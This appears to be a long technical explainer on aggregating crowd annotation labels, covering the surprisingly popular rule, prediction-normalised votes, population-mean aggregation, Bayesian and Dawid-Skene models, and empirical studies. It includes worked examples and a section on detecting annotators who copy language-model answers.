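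For example, suppose that 20 out of 100 annotators choose (a), 25 choose (b), and the other 55 would want the comment removed only if it is a threat. Beforehand, the comment is equally likely to be a threat or not. Of those 55, 40% choose (c) if it is a threat and 20% if it isn't, so the total for removal is 42% if it is a threat and 31% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, people who choose (c) predict a total of 38.3% and people who choose (d) predict 35.7%. The median prediction is 35.7% in both cases, so the mechanism removes the comment if it is a threat and keeps it if it isn't.

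Annotators who chose (a) have nothing to gain by lying, because the mechanism already treats them the way they would lie to be treated. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that when everyone answers truthfully, no group of voters has more than a tiny amount to gain by lying together, and that the chance of a wrong result shrinks exponentially as the number of voters open to evidence grows.

However, the mechanism is a poor fit for most paid annotation. If 51% of annotators choose (a), the comment is removed whether or not it is a threat. The mechanism also requires annotators to know how many of the others have fixed preferences, and they are unlikely to know this. Finally, a worker who expects a project to drop people for admitting to bias has a good reason not to choose (a) or (b), which the model does not account for.

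A project that wants a factual label can use the median without the rest. It can also assign items at random, so that workers can't choose the ones they care about. Random assignment protects against biased individuals but does little if much of the available workforce shares the same bias.

### Workers who answer with a language model

Some workers may paste an item into a language model and submit its answer. This would be hard to detect, since a single click leaves no writing style to examine. Gold questions expose careless workers, but not those whose model answers them correctly.

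If the model is right, copying it can help. Suppose 20% of the workers on the Reno question copy a model that correctly answers "west" and predicts that 15% of people will give that answer. "West" then gets 44% of the votes, while the average prediction for it is 12.2%. Majority voting would still give the wrong answer, but the SP rule would choose "west" by a wider margin than before.

The proof requires independent votes, but workers who copy the same model's answer contribute only one piece of evidence between them. Suppose that 40 of 100 workers do this, and that the model is as likely as a person to choose a given label on items of this kind. The vote share then varies by chance about as much as it would with six independent workers. Hiring more people barely helps, because if a share *m* of the crowd copies one answer, a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most 1/*m*² independent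 votes, which is 6.25 when *m* is 40%. The problem would be smaller if workers used different models, to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

When the model is wrong, the rule's accuracy depends heavily on the predictions submitted with the model's answer. If the model answers "not west" on the Reno question and predicts 10% for "west", as misled people do, the rule still gives the correct label until about 65% of workers copy the model. If those workers enter 50% instead, they have the same effect as people who click the wrong default, and the limit falls to 27%.

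An unusual mistake is more dangerous. In the earlier easy example, 95% of careful workers are right, and their average prediction for the wrong label is 10%. Suppose some workers use a model that applies an exception that isn't in the guidelines and predicts that only 10% of people will notice it. The method can't distinguish these workers from an expert minority, so the wrong label wins once they make up more than about 5% of the crowd. A majority vote would still give the right label until they made up nearly half.

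The truth serum would make this worse by paying workers who copy the mistake. If 20% of workers copied it, the wrong label would get 24% of the votes against a predicted 10%. Everyone who chose that label would get an information score of 0.88, while everyone who chose the correct label would get −0.17.

As a precaution, the project can run the items through several common models itself and keep their answers. Agreement with a model on a correct label is weak evidence of copying, because careful people give that answer too. Repeatedly sharing a model's rare mistakes is stronger evidence. If an SP label wins only because of votes from workers who show this pattern, the project should have someone else check the item before overruling the majority.

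## Computing the label from votes and predictions

A spreadsheet is enough to apply the surprisingly popular (SP) rule when there are two labels. Suppose each annotator has labelled a comment "violation" or "no violation" and predicted what percentage of the others would choose "violation".

1. *Find the vote share.* Divide the number of "violation" votes by the number of annotators who voted on the comment.
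2. *Find the average predicted vote share.* Average everyone's predictions for "violation", including those of annotators who voted against it.
3. *Compare the two.* If the vote share is higher than the average prediction, the label is "violation". If it is lower, the label is "no violation".
4. *Settle ties.* If the two are equal, keep the majority's label.

Exact ties are rare when annotators enter percentages, but a unanimous vote can produce one. If everyone votes "violation" and predicts 100%, the actual and predicted vote shares are both 100%. Keeping the majority's label is sensible here, and the rule can never overturn a unanimous vote because no average prediction can exceed 100%. In an experiment with two price groups, Chen and colleagues assigned every tie to the higher group. A fixed default is simple, but it favours one label for no reason.

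Missing predictions can change the result if they come mostly from one camp. In the 2017 state-capital studies, people who voted "false" predicted on average that 51% of others would do the same, while people who voted "true" predicted 27%. If 40 out of 100 people vote "false", the average prediction is 36.6% and "false" wins. If half of the 60 "true" voters then skip the prediction, the simple average rises to 40.7% and "false" loses, although nobody has changed their vote. To avoid this, a project can average each camp's predictions separately and weight the two averages by the camps' votes:

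0.40 × 51% + 0.60 × 27% = 36.6%.

This works if the people who skipped the question would have predicted much the same as others who voted the same way. Annotators who never saw an item should count in neither figure. In the skin lesion study, for example, some images went to only 12 or 13 of the 25 dermatologists.

### Why three labels are harder

With three or more labels, several can get more votes than predicted, and the one that exceeds its predicted vote by the most may be wrong. Suppose annotators must label a comment as sarcasm, praise or neutral, and the three are equally likely beforehand. The comment is sarcastic, but few people notice. The table shows how ideal annotators would vote if each label were the correct one, and what votes they would predict on average when the comment is sarcastic.

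| | Sarcasm | Praise | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes if the comment is sarcasm (actual) | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Votes if it is praise | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| Votes if it is neutral | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Average predicted vote share | 6.8% | 51.7% | 41.5% |
| Actual minus predicted | +3.2 | +8.3 | −11.5 |

"Praise" gets more votes than predicted because annotators allow for the possibility that the comment is neutral, in which case few people would call it praise. Its gap is also larger than that of "sarcasm", which few people choose whatever the true label is, so its vote share can't exceed the prediction by much. Asking separately about each label ("Is this praise or not?") would not help if people answered the same way, since "praise" would still get 60% of the votes against a predicted 51.7%.

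### The prediction-normalised vote

Prelec and colleagues solved this problem with a score that they call the prediction-normalised vote. For a label *k*, it is

score of *k* = (vote share of *k*) × Σᵢ (share for *i* predicted by *k*-voters ÷ share for *k* predicted by *i*-voters).

The sum runs over all labels *i*, including *k*, and the ratio is 1 when *i* = *k*. Annotators therefore have to predict the share of every label, and the project averages the predictions of those who voted for the same label. The label with the highest score wins.

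For example, suppose that a comment could be A (no violation), B (harassment) or C (spam). The annotators vote and predict as follows:

| Camp | Share of votes | Predicts for A | Predicts for B | Predicts for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-voters | 50% | 71.2% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| B-voters | 40% | 61.25% | 25% | 13.75% |
| C-voters | 10% | 61.25% | 13.75% | 25% |

The scores are:

- A: 0.50 × (1 + 14.4/61.25 + 14.4/61.25) ≈ 0.74
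- B: 0.40 × (61.25/14.4 + 1 + 13.75/13.75) ≈ 2.5
- C: 0.10 × (61.25/14.4 + 13.75/13.75 + 1) ≈ 0.63

B wins, so the label is "harassment", although "no violation" got more votes.

Each ratio in the formula measures how common votes for one label are relative to votes for another, averaged over all the possible worlds. B-voters expect 61.25% of others to vote A, while A-voters expect 14.4% to vote B, so by Bayes' rule A-votes are on average 61.25/14.4 ≈ 4.25 times as common as B-votes. Together, the ratios give the share of votes that each label would get on average before anyone looks at the comment, which here is 68% for A and 16% each for B and C. Each label's score is its actual share divided by this average share, which gives 50/68 for A, 40/16 for B and 10/16 for C.

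The prediction-normalised vote thus still compares actual with expected votes, but as a ratio instead of a difference, so rare labels are not at a disadvantage. In the sarcasm example, the shares expected beforehand are 6.7% for "sarcasm", 50% for "praise" and 43.3% for "neutral". "Sarcasm" scores 10/6.7 = 1.5, "praise" 1.2 and "neutral" 0.69, so the correct label wins. With only two labels, the score always selects the same label as the SP rule, because both reduce to the break-even condition.

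Dividing by predictions makes the scores too sensitive to small predictions. Suppose that the A-voters in the harassment example predict 2% for C instead of 14.4%, and add the difference to their prediction for A. C's score jumps from 0.63 to about 3.3, and "spam" wins with a tenth of the votes. This happens whenever the A-voters' prediction for C is below about 2.7%. If they all predict 0%, the score is infinite. Few people can tell whether a label will get 2% or 5% of the votes, so the people running a project should be suspicious of a rare label that wins this way.

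Camps can also be tiny. With ten annotators, C's camp in the example would be a single person, whose guesses would be used in place of a group average. A label with no votes has no camp, and the simplest solution is to leave it out of the calculation.

Hosseini and colleagues apply the same formula to rankings and look for conditions under which the correct answer scores at least twice as high as any other. That margin leaves room for sampling error, and a project could use it as a rule of thumb. The harassment verdict would meet it, since 2.5 is more than three times 0.74, but the sarcasm verdict would not.

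### When the score picks the wrong label

Theorem 3 of the 2017 paper states that the correct label has the highest prediction-normalised vote if, in addition, people who vote for a label give it a higher probability than people who vote for any other label do. The theorem also assumes that there is one kind of evidence for each label, and that everyone with the same kind votes the same way.

That condition may sound trivial, but Prelec and colleagues give an example in which it fails:

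| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-voters | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| B-voters | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| C-voters | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Everyone votes for the label they think most likely. B-voters have evidence that rules out C, which makes both A and B more likely, and they end up giving A a higher probability than the A-voters do. Each label's score is proportional to the probability its voters give to the correct label. If A is correct, B beats A by 45 to 40 however many annotators there are, so the method selects B.

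This could easily happen with real labels. An annotator who knows that a phrase can't be spam may still be unsure whether it is harassment or a harmless joke. A project can check for the problem by asking a sample of annotators for a probability for every label, then checking whether those who voted for each label give it a higher probability than other annotators do.

Sometimes the correct label gets no votes. Prelec and colleagues imagine three equally likely coins, one biased 2:1 towards heads, one biased 2:1 towards tails and one fair. The same could happen if each annotator reads one random sentence of a review that is mostly positive, mostly negative or balanced, with the same odds as the coins. Someone who reads a positive sentence gives "mostly positive" a probability of 4/9, "balanced" 3/9 and "mostly negative" 2/9. Someone who reads a negative sentence swaps the first and last of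 these, so nobody votes "balanced". A rule that picks only from labels with votes therefore can't choose it, even when it is correct.

Prelec and colleagues sketch a solution that uses more information. Annotators report which kind of sentence they read, predict what others read, and give a probability for each label. From the predictions and probabilities, the analyst can calculate how many positive sentences to expect under each label. If half of the annotators report a positive sentence, only the label "balanced" fits. But real evidence is rarely so easy to name. An annotator who finds a comment vaguely threatening could not pick the signal they received from a fixed list.

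### Population-mean-based aggregation

Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking only for probabilities. Their procedure, population-mean-based aggregation, has four steps:

1. Ask every annotator for the probability of each label, and average the answers.
2. Choose at least as many annotators as there are labels, with sufficiently different beliefs, and ask them what they expect the crowd's average probabilities to be.
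3. Use their answers to work out what the average would be if each label were correct.
4. Choose the label for which that calculated average is closest to the actual one.

The third step works because an ideal annotator's expectation is a weighted mixture of the averages in the possible worlds, just as a predicted vote share is. In the Philadelphia model, "yes" voters give "yes" a probability of 2/3 and "no" voters give it 1/6. Ideal "yes" voters would expect the crowd's average probability for "yes" to be 59.5%, and ideal "no" voters 52.4%. If *Y* is the average in the "yes" world and *N* the average in the "no" world, then

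2/3 × *Y* + 1/3 × *N* = 59.5%

1/6 × *Y* + 5/6 × *N* = 52.4%.

The solution is *Y* ≈ 64% and *N* ≈ 50%. The crowd's actual average is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/6 = 50%, which matches *N*, so the answer is "no".

More labels add more equations of the same kind, and these have a single solution only if the chosen annotators' beliefs differ enough. In the review example, if each annotator reads one sentence, there are only two possible sets of beliefs, too few for three labels. If each read two sentences, there would be three sets, and the procedure would work.

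Chen and colleagues also construct a case in which both of the earlier methods fail. There are three labels and three kinds of evidence, and each kind favours a different label:

| | Probability of label 1 | Probability of label 2 | Probability of label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of evidence | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| Second kind | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| Third kind | 44% | 6% | 50% |

If label 1 is correct, the crowd's average probabilities are 43.1%, 27.4% and 29.5%. An annotator with the first kind of evidence expects 42.9%, 24.8% and 32.3%, so label 1 exceeds the expectation by 0.2 points and label 2 by 2.6. Only label 3 exceeds what an annotator with the second kind of evidence expects. A wrong label is therefore the most surprisingly popular, whichever annotator makes the prediction. The prediction-normalised vote also fails, ranking label 1 last because its voters believe in it least.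 These failures don't contradict Theorem 3, because the example was built to violate the theorem's condition. Population-mean-based aggregation doesn't need that condition, since the three worlds have different averages.

This method is harder for annotators. They must divide 100% between all the labels to give their own probabilities, then do it again to predict the crowd's average, which is more abstract than a vote count. For two labels, Chen and colleagues describe an easier version in which most people only vote. Two annotators who voted differently also give their own probability and predict the vote share.

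Because real answers are noisy, Chen and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of answer from many people and fitting the equations by least squares, the standard way to fit a line to scattered points. They also prove how many people are enough to guarantee a given accuracy. With the averages in the Philadelphia model, their formula requires at least 9,000 people for a 95% chance of the right answer. Far fewer would probably be enough, since such guarantees cover the worst case, but the formula doesn't help a project with ten annotators per item.

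### The NFT experiment

To test the procedure, Chen and colleagues asked 199 people at the National University of Singapore to price NFTs, unique digital items, often artworks, that people trade online. Each participant saw 10 NFTs out of a set of 20 and received a fixed 7 Singapore dollars. For each NFT, they divided 100% among four price ranges (up to 250 dollars, 250 to 7,500, 7,500 to 21,500, and above) and then estimated the other participants' average answer. Beforehand, they practised on an example about rain and took a six-question quiz about NFTs and cryptocurrencies. The researchers used the quiz results to reduce the noise in participants' stated beliefs.

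The researchers measured how many ranges each method was off by:

| Method | Average error | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Population-mean-based aggregation | 1.25 ranges | 5 of 20 |
| Range with the highest average probability | 1.50 ranges | 3 of 20 |
| Range that participants expected others to favour | 1.40 ranges | 5 of 20 |

The first difference is barely significant on one test (p = 0.048) and not significant on another (p = 0.094). The difference from the third method is not significant on either test.

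None of these results is good. Picking a range at random for each NFT would give an average error of 1.2, and always picking the second-lowest range would give 0.85. The participants probably knew very little about NFT prices.

To compare their method, population-mean-based aggregation, with the SP rule, the researchers merged the ranges into two groups, "low" and "high", and compared average probabilities instead of votes. Their method put 12 of the 20 NFTs in the correct group and the SP rule put 10, while labeling every NFT "low" would have been right for 11. The difference between the two methods was not significant across all 20 NFTs (p = 0.27). It became significant when the researchers left out the most expensive range, where their method was wrong on all four NFTs and the SP rule was right on three. The evidence for population-mean-based aggregation is therefore much weaker than the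 theory behind it.

The quiz adjustment also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that knowledge of NFTs affects people's predictions about others only by changing their own beliefs about the price. Someone who knows the market may also know better what beginners think. Without the adjustment, the results were in the same direction but weaker.

### Small panels

All of these methods are exact only for an unlimited crowd, but annotation projects often use three or five people per item. Hosseini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied how many votes and predictions even the basic SP rule needs.

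With a small panel, surprisingly popular voting can choose the wrong label even on an easy item. Suppose that 10% of all potential annotators favour a wrong label, and that the average prediction for it is 15%. In a large crowd, the wrong label gets a smaller share of the vote than predicted, so the method rejects it. But in a panel of five, a single vote is 20%, so one vote for the wrong label is enough for the method to choose it. The chance of at least one such vote is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, whereas a majority vote among five people would choose the wrong label less than 1% of the time. With 30 annotators, the wrong label needs five votes, which it gets 18% of the time. With 100, it needs 16, which it gets 4% of the time.

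One precaution is to overturn the majority only if the other label's vote share beats its prediction by a minimum margin. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the wrong label in this example needs more than 25% of the votes, and its chance of winning in a panel of five falls from 41% to 8%. The margin prevents many regressions (overturns that replace a correct label) but also some rescues (overturns that correct a wrong one). In the Reno example, 30% of people know the correct answer and the average prediction for it is 11.5%. With five annotators, adding the margin lowers the SP rule's chance of getting the answer right from 83% to 47%.

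Whether the margin is worthwhile depends on how many items are easy and how many are misleading. The next table applies the same figures to a hypothetical dataset of 900 easy items and 100 misleading ones like the Reno question.

| Annotators per item | Wrong labels with a majority vote | Wrong labels with the SP rule | Wrong labels with the SP rule and a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 | 385 | 126 |
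| 30 | 99 | 159 | 23 |
| 100 | 100 | 36 | 3 |

With five annotators, the SP rule introduces far more errors than it corrects, and the majority vote is the best choice even after adding the margin. With 30, the SP rule is the worst of the three methods without the margin and by far the best with it. These figures assume that the average predictions are always 15% and about 11.5%, so a real project will probably have more errors.

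The example is also a fairly hard case for the SP rule, because the true and predicted support for the wrong label differ by only five points. In simulations with 30 ideal respondents, Prelec and colleagues found that the majority vote never did significantly better than the SP rule. But they drew the strength of the evidence at random, so near-unanimous items were probably less common than in most annotation projects.

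A project could also use the margin to decide which items need more votes. In the dataset above, about 330 items have exactly one dissenting vote among the first five, which is enough for the dissenting answer to win without the margin but not with it. Asking 25 more people about each of these items would take about 8,300 votes, compared with 25,000 for the whole dataset. This approach would still miss the about 17 misleading items on which none of the first five annotators knows the answer.

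### A statistical model of noisy annotators

A fixed margin treats a 10-point gap among five people the same as one among 100. McCoy and Prelec's possible worlds model is a statistical model that accounts for the size of the panel and the noise in the answers. It returns a probability for each label instead of just picking one.

The model starts from the same assumptions as the 2017 proof but allows for human error. People usually, but not always, vote for the answer they think more likely, and their predictions scatter around the ideal ones. The analyst doesn't know the prior, the frequency of each signal in each world, the amount of noise or the correct answer. A computer tries tens of thousands of combinations of these, returning more often to those that fit the votes and predictions well. If "yes" is the correct answer in 80% of these visits, the probability of "yes" is 80%.

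On the 490 items from the 2017 studies, the model made 27% fewer errors than a majority vote. Its answers did not differ significantly from those of the SP rule, so the extra computation added little accuracy. But its probabilities are useful, because a project could accept a change to the majority's label only when the new label's probability is above, say, 90%, and send the other proposed changes to a reviewer. The model did better than the SP rule in all seven studies on a measure that rewards high probabilities for correct answers and penalises them for wrong ones.

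When McCoy and Prelec removed the predictions from the data, the model's results became almost identical to a majority vote, so its advantage came from the predictions and not from more sophisticated statistics. There is also some evidence that the model's hidden quantities correspond to something real. For the state capitals, its estimate of the common prior was higher for cities that appeared more often alongside their state on the internet, with correlations of about 0.5.

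The model can also pool several items that the same people have answered. Each person then has an expertise score between 0 and 1, which raises their chance of receiving the correct signal. If that chance is normally 40% on an item, someone with a score of 0.5 has a 70% chance, halfway from 40% to 100%. Pooling made the results significantly more accurate, but the improvement was small except in two of the state-capital studies. Adding people's confidence to the model made almost no difference.

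Unlike some methods that pool items, the possible worlds model doesn't need a label to mean the same thing in every item. McCoy and Prelec tested this by swapping "true" and "false" in half of the questions. The possible worlds model was almost unaffected, while a rival model that estimates each person's tendency to answer "true" did no better than chance in four of the studies. This matters for tasks such as choosing the better of two chatbot replies, where "first" and "second" have no consistent meaning across items.

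The model handles random errors in predictions better than shared ones. It assumes that predictions centre on the ideal value, so if most annotators overestimate how often others will choose a rare label, the model treats that error as evidence about the possible worlds. Its starting assumptions may also suit trivia better than a dataset in which nearly every comment is harmless. McCoy and Prelec suggest building in known base rates, such as the proportion of lesions that are malignant.

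*A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom Based on Predicting Opinions of Others* (McCoy and Prelec, 2024) is a later version, published in Management Science. The 2017 version covers only two labels. It describes how to extend the method to more, mainly by adding noise to the predictions differently, but does not test the extension.

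## Whether unidentified experts can be found

Every method of computing a label from votes and predictions relies on the inference that a minority larger than people expected probably knows something the others don't. That inference can be wrong, and the people running a project will have trouble noticing if they don't know who their experts are.

The surprisingly popular (SP) rule gives more weight to voters who expect more disagreement, so one "west" vote in the Reno example counts as much as 8.5 votes for "not west". The rule doesn't measure expertise directly. Experts stand out only because they know the common mistake and expect to be outnumbered, while the majority doesn't expect them to disagree.

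Prelec told Scientific American that some evidence is widely known, while other evidence is "concentrated in small groups". But small groups can also share false beliefs, so the minority is not necessarily right.

### How a misinformed minority passes for experts

Suppose that a platform has changed its rule on quoted slurs, and 10% of its annotators still work from the old guidelines. On a comment that quotes a slur, the other 90% correctly vote "no violation" and predict that only 3% of people will vote "violation". The 10% with the old guidelines vote "violation". They have noticed that colleagues rarely agree with them on such comments, so they predict 10%. The average predicted vote share for "violation" is

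0.90 × 3% + 0.10 × 10% = 2.7% + 1% = 3.7%.

The actual share is 10%, so the SP rule selects "violation" and overturns a correct majority of 90%. With these predictions, the misinformed minority would win with any share above 3.2%. The 10-point minimum margin from the previous section would block this overturn, but it would not block one if 20% of annotators had the old guidelines and predicted a 20% share for "violation", because the gap would then be 13.6 points.

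Surprisingly popular voting assumes that everyone knows how the votes would split in each possible world, and that assumption fails here. Ideal annotators would know that 10% of people vote "violation" even when the comment breaks no rule, and that more would do so if it did break one, so none of them would predict less than 10%. The 90% predict 3% because they don't know that some of their colleagues are using old guidelines.

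An expert minority could produce the same figures. Suppose annotators share a prior of about 32% that the comment contains a coded insult. If it does, 10% of them recognise the insult and vote "violation", and if it doesn't, nobody does. By Bayes' rule, those who recognise it are certain and predict that 10% of annotators will vote "violation", while everyone else gives the insult a 30% chance and predicts 3%. Here "violation" is the correct label. Since the votes and predictions are the same in both cases, no calculation based on them can tell the two minorities apart, and the project needs other information about the annotators or the comment.

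Misinformed annotators do less harm if they don't realise they are a minority. If the annotators with the old guidelines expected more than 73% of others to agree with them, the rule would keep the correct label. A new recruit who has the wrong document and assumes everyone else has it too therefore does less harm than an experienced annotator who is used to being outvoted.

### The Browns, the Steelers and a corrected result

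In *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi report applying the SP rule to Mechanical Turk workers who predicted the results of an American football season and rated themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about the sport. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% of this group picked the Browns, and the average prediction of that share was 20%. The rule therefore picked the Browns, but the Steelers won. The group had about 18 members in an average week, so the gap of two percentage points amounted to less than half of one person's vote.

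It is hard to say whether the Browns voters were misinformed. Some may have picked their own team out of loyalty. Others may have judged correctly that the Browns had a better chance than people thought, even if the Browns were still less likely to win than their opponents. In another game, 42% picked the Seattle Seahawks against an expected 34%, and the Seahawks won. Requiring a 10-point margin would have blocked this good pick as well as the bad Browns pick.

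Lee and colleagues first reported that the rule had picked the winner in 174 of the season's 256 games. A coding error had led them to use the wrong predictions and confidence ratings in some analyses, and the corrected figure is 170. The original figure was slightly above the majority vote of the same workers and that of a panel of media experts, but the corrected figure is slightly below both. The rule was still more accurate than 69 of the 94 media experts.

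The corrected counts also show that the predictions helped little. The SP rule was right in 41 games where the workers' majority was wrong or tied, and wrong in 39 games where the majority was right. When the rule disagreed with the majority, it was therefore right about half the time.

### Three studies that tested people's knowledge

Lee and colleagues had not planned to single out the self-rated experts, and people often misjudge their own knowledge. Rutchick and colleagues therefore registered their plans before collecting data and gave people a quiz. The table shows how many contests each method predicted correctly, with half a point for a tie.

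| Study and group | Contests | Majority vote | SP rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 216 | 116.5 (53.9%) | 111 (51.4%) |
| Football, students with high quiz scores | 216 | 127.5 (59.0%) | 130 (60.2%) |
| US elections, all Mechanical Turk workers | 110 | 87 (79.1%) | 88 (80.0%) |
| US elections, self-rated experts | 110 | 85 (77.3%) | 79 (71.8%) |
| US elections, workers with perfect quiz scores | 110 | 87.5 (79.6%) | 91 (82.7%) |
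| Basketball, mostly fans | 465 | 306.5 (65.9%) | 313 (67.3%) |

Among all the football students, the SP rule did worse than the average student, who was right 52.8% of the time. The high scorers were the 46 students in the top fifth on the quiz. In the election study, the rule did worst relative to a majority vote among people who merely called themselves experts. A project that asks annotators to rate their own expertise could therefore make the rule less accurate.

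The basketball participants came mainly from online forums for basketball fans and sports bettors. They averaged 12.6 out of 19 on a quiz, compared with 3.4 for students and 3.7 for Mechanical Turk workers. Only this study, of the three, rewarded accurate predictions of other people's picks, with a weekly $10 gift card for the best, so knowledge may not be the only reason for the good result. Rutchick and colleagues departed from their registered plan in this study and call it somewhat exploratory.

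For the two groups with high quiz scores and the basketball participants combined, the SP rule led by only 12.5 contests out of 791, or 1.6%. If two equally good methods disagreed about 50 of the 465 basketball games, their totals could easily differ by seven games by chance, and the actual difference was 6.5. A gain of 1.6 percentage points would still be useful in annotation, where it would correct 1,600 labels in a dataset of 100,000. But Rutchick and colleagues describe their findings as inconclusive, and statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat the SP rule in all three studies.

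### What a knowledge test changes

A project that has to test its annotators before the SP rule helps could instead take a majority vote among those who pass. In the football study, limiting the vote to high scorers raised the majority's accuracy by about five points, and switching to the SP rule added about one more. In the election study, the same limit raised the majority's accuracy by only half a point, and the switch added about three. Collecting predictions from a tested group can therefore be worthwhile, although the three points in the election study amount to 3.5 races.

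A test may also be needed only for forecasting. Rutchick and colleagues note that the rule had worked for non-experts on questions with known answers, such as state capitals. Choosing a label based on a guideline or the meaning of a word is more like answering one of those questions than predicting a football result.

Participants predicted the votes of everyone in the study, so the analyses of the high scorers compared their votes with their predictions for a more mixed group. A project that plans to keep only some of its annotators should select them first, then ask them to predict the votes of the selected group.

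Many annotation projects already test people with gold questions, but ordinary ones may not identify experts. Suppose 30% of annotators know an exception in the guidelines and 70% don't. If the gold questions are all easy, both groups might get 95% of them right. The test would remove careless workers, but only about 30% of the remaining annotators would know the exception.

Now suppose the project uses five gold questions about the exception. Annotators who know it get each question right 90% of the time, and other annotators do so 30% of the time. With a pass mark of four out of five, 92% of those who know the exception pass, as do 3% of the others. People who know it then make up about 93% of the remaining annotators, so a majority vote is enough.

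But to write those questions, the managers must already know which exception people are missing, and it would be easier to explain it to everyone. The SP rule is most useful for mistakes that nobody running the project has noticed, and it could also help the managers find them. If the rule often overturns the majority on quoted slurs in favor of the same few annotators, the guideline writers can label one of those items themselves to see whether these annotators are experts or are using an old copy of the guidelines.

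### Weighting people by what they expect of others

An annotator who expects more disagreement does not necessarily have better evidence. A dermatologist who sees an obvious tumour may expect 95% of colleagues to agree, so the SP rule gives this vote a weight of 5. It gives a weight of 50 to the vote of a hesitant colleague who guesses "benign" and expects half of the others to agree.

Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022), in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, developed a version of the SP rule that also uses confidence. In theory, it always gives more weight to people with more informative evidence, which the original does not always do. In their experiments, people who were right more often on similar questions had more influence on the result, and the new version outperformed the original on a set of 500 questions.

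Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, use a simpler weight. Each person gives a probability that a statement is true and predicts the average probability that others will give. The person's weight is the absolute difference between the two numbers. If everyone reasons ideally from a common prior, this difference is proportional to how far the person's private evidence has moved them from that prior.

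In the Philadelphia model, "yes" voters give "yes" a probability of 67% and expect an average of about 60%. "No" voters give it 17% and expect an average of about 52%. These gaps are roughly 7 and 36 points, so each "no" voter gets five times as much weight as each "yes" voter. The simple average probability of "yes" is 50%, but the weighted average is 31%, which makes "no", the correct answer, more likely.

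Martinie and colleagues tested the method on 500 school science statements, such as "Omnivores only eat meat", at five levels of difficulty. Their analysis included 459 Mechanical Turk workers, who each judged 100 statements for a flat $4. The researchers also moved the weighted averages closer to 0% or 100%, using a formula that turns 31% into about 12%. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, the method scored 6.2 points higher than a simple average adjusted in the same way. The gain was about 9 points on the hardest statements and not statistically significant on the easiest.

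This is some of the better evidence that an ordinary paid crowd contains experts whom predictions can reveal, at least on factual questions. When the researchers tried the method on earlier forecasts of college basketball games, its results did not differ significantly from those of a simple average. They suggest that crowd may have had no experts.

A misinformed minority can badly distort this method's result, because annotators whose own estimates are close to the average they expect have almost no influence, even when they are right. Suppose that 10% of annotators give a wrong label a probability of 95% and expect the crowd to average 12%. The other 90% give it 5% and expect an average of 7%. The simple average is 14%, which is low enough to reject the label. But the misinformed annotators have a weight of 83 each and the others a weight of 2, so the weighted average is 79%.

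Another approach is to correct the crowd's average without weighting anyone. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, collects the same two numbers from each person and compares two percentages:

- the percentage of people whose own probability is above the crowd's actual average
- the percentage of people whose prediction of that average is too high

If the crowd's average is accurate, the share of people's own probabilities above it should equal the share of their predictions above it. In the Philadelphia model, these shares are 67% and 100%, which suggests that the average of 50% is too high. The method therefore replaces it with 17%, the value that 100% of people's own probabilities meet or exceed, so the answer is again "no".

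In experiments, Peker's method did well with moderate to large crowds whose members strongly disagreed. But it is no safer against the misinformed minority in the last example. No prediction there is above the actual average of 14%, so the method treats that average as too low and raises the wrong label's probability to 95%, the highest anyone gave.

### Learning who is reliable from many items

If the same annotators label many items, a project can also estimate their reliability without asking for predictions or using gold questions. The best-known method is a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. As Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, the model estimates how often each annotator chooses each label when a given label is correct. Since the correct labels are unknown, the computer typically starts with the majority's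 labels and uses them to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then works out new labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

This works well when annotators make different mistakes, but it can fail when most of them make the same mistake. Suppose ten annotators label 1,000 comments. On 900 ordinary comments, each annotator is right 95% of the time. The other 100 depend on an exception that only three annotators know, so those three always label them correctly and the other seven always label them incorrectly.

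The majority gets all 100 of those comments wrong. Judged against the majority's labels, the seven appear to be 95.5% accurate and the three experts 85.5%, but their true accuracies are the reverse. In a simplified model with one accuracy per annotator, the weight of a vote is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator is right. Each of the seven gets a weight of 3.05 and each expert 1.77, so the experts' share of the total weight falls from 30% to 20%. Repeating the steps does not help, because the new labels for those comments contain the same mistake.

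The model makes this error because it assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the correct label is fixed. Under that assumption, seven people would be extremely unlikely to make the same mistake 100 times, so the model treats their answers as correct.

Modeling item difficulty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. GLAD, a model from 2009, gives each item a difficulty and each annotator an ability. On the hardest items, a good annotator's chance of being right falls to 50% but never below it. GLAD therefore can't represent misleading items, which most good annotators get wrong.

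These models can still find an expert minority if its members also do better on ordinary items. Suppose that the three annotators who know the exception are right on 99% of the ordinary comments and the other seven on only 65%. Once the model has inferred the correct labels for the ordinary comments, the three have a combined weight of 6.3 and the seven 5.4, so the three outvote the seven on the comments that depend on the exception. The models find annotators who are good at the task in general, whereas the SP rule can identify those who know the exception even if they are no better than the others on ordinary comments.

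### Rare labels and newer models

An annotator may be good at recognising harmless comments and bad at recognising threats. Singer and colleagues prove that a majority vote will eventually find a rare label if enough of the crowd can recognise it. If those annotators are right at least 90% of the time and the rest nearly always miss the label, the guarantee applies only when more than about 56% of the crowd can recognise it, so it does not cover an expert minority.

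Their own model, CC-Rasch, gives each annotator a separate ability for each label and each item a separate difficulty for each label. It can therefore learn that a crowd tends to miss threats, and then require fewer votes to label an item "threat". Unlike the SP rule, it needs many items to do this.

Singer and colleagues tested the model on a large collection of real datasets. On the 16 datasets with two labels, it found an average of 86% of the items with the rarer label. Majority voting found 73%, and Dawid and Skene's model found 81%. PLAT, an older method designed for rare labels, also found 86%.

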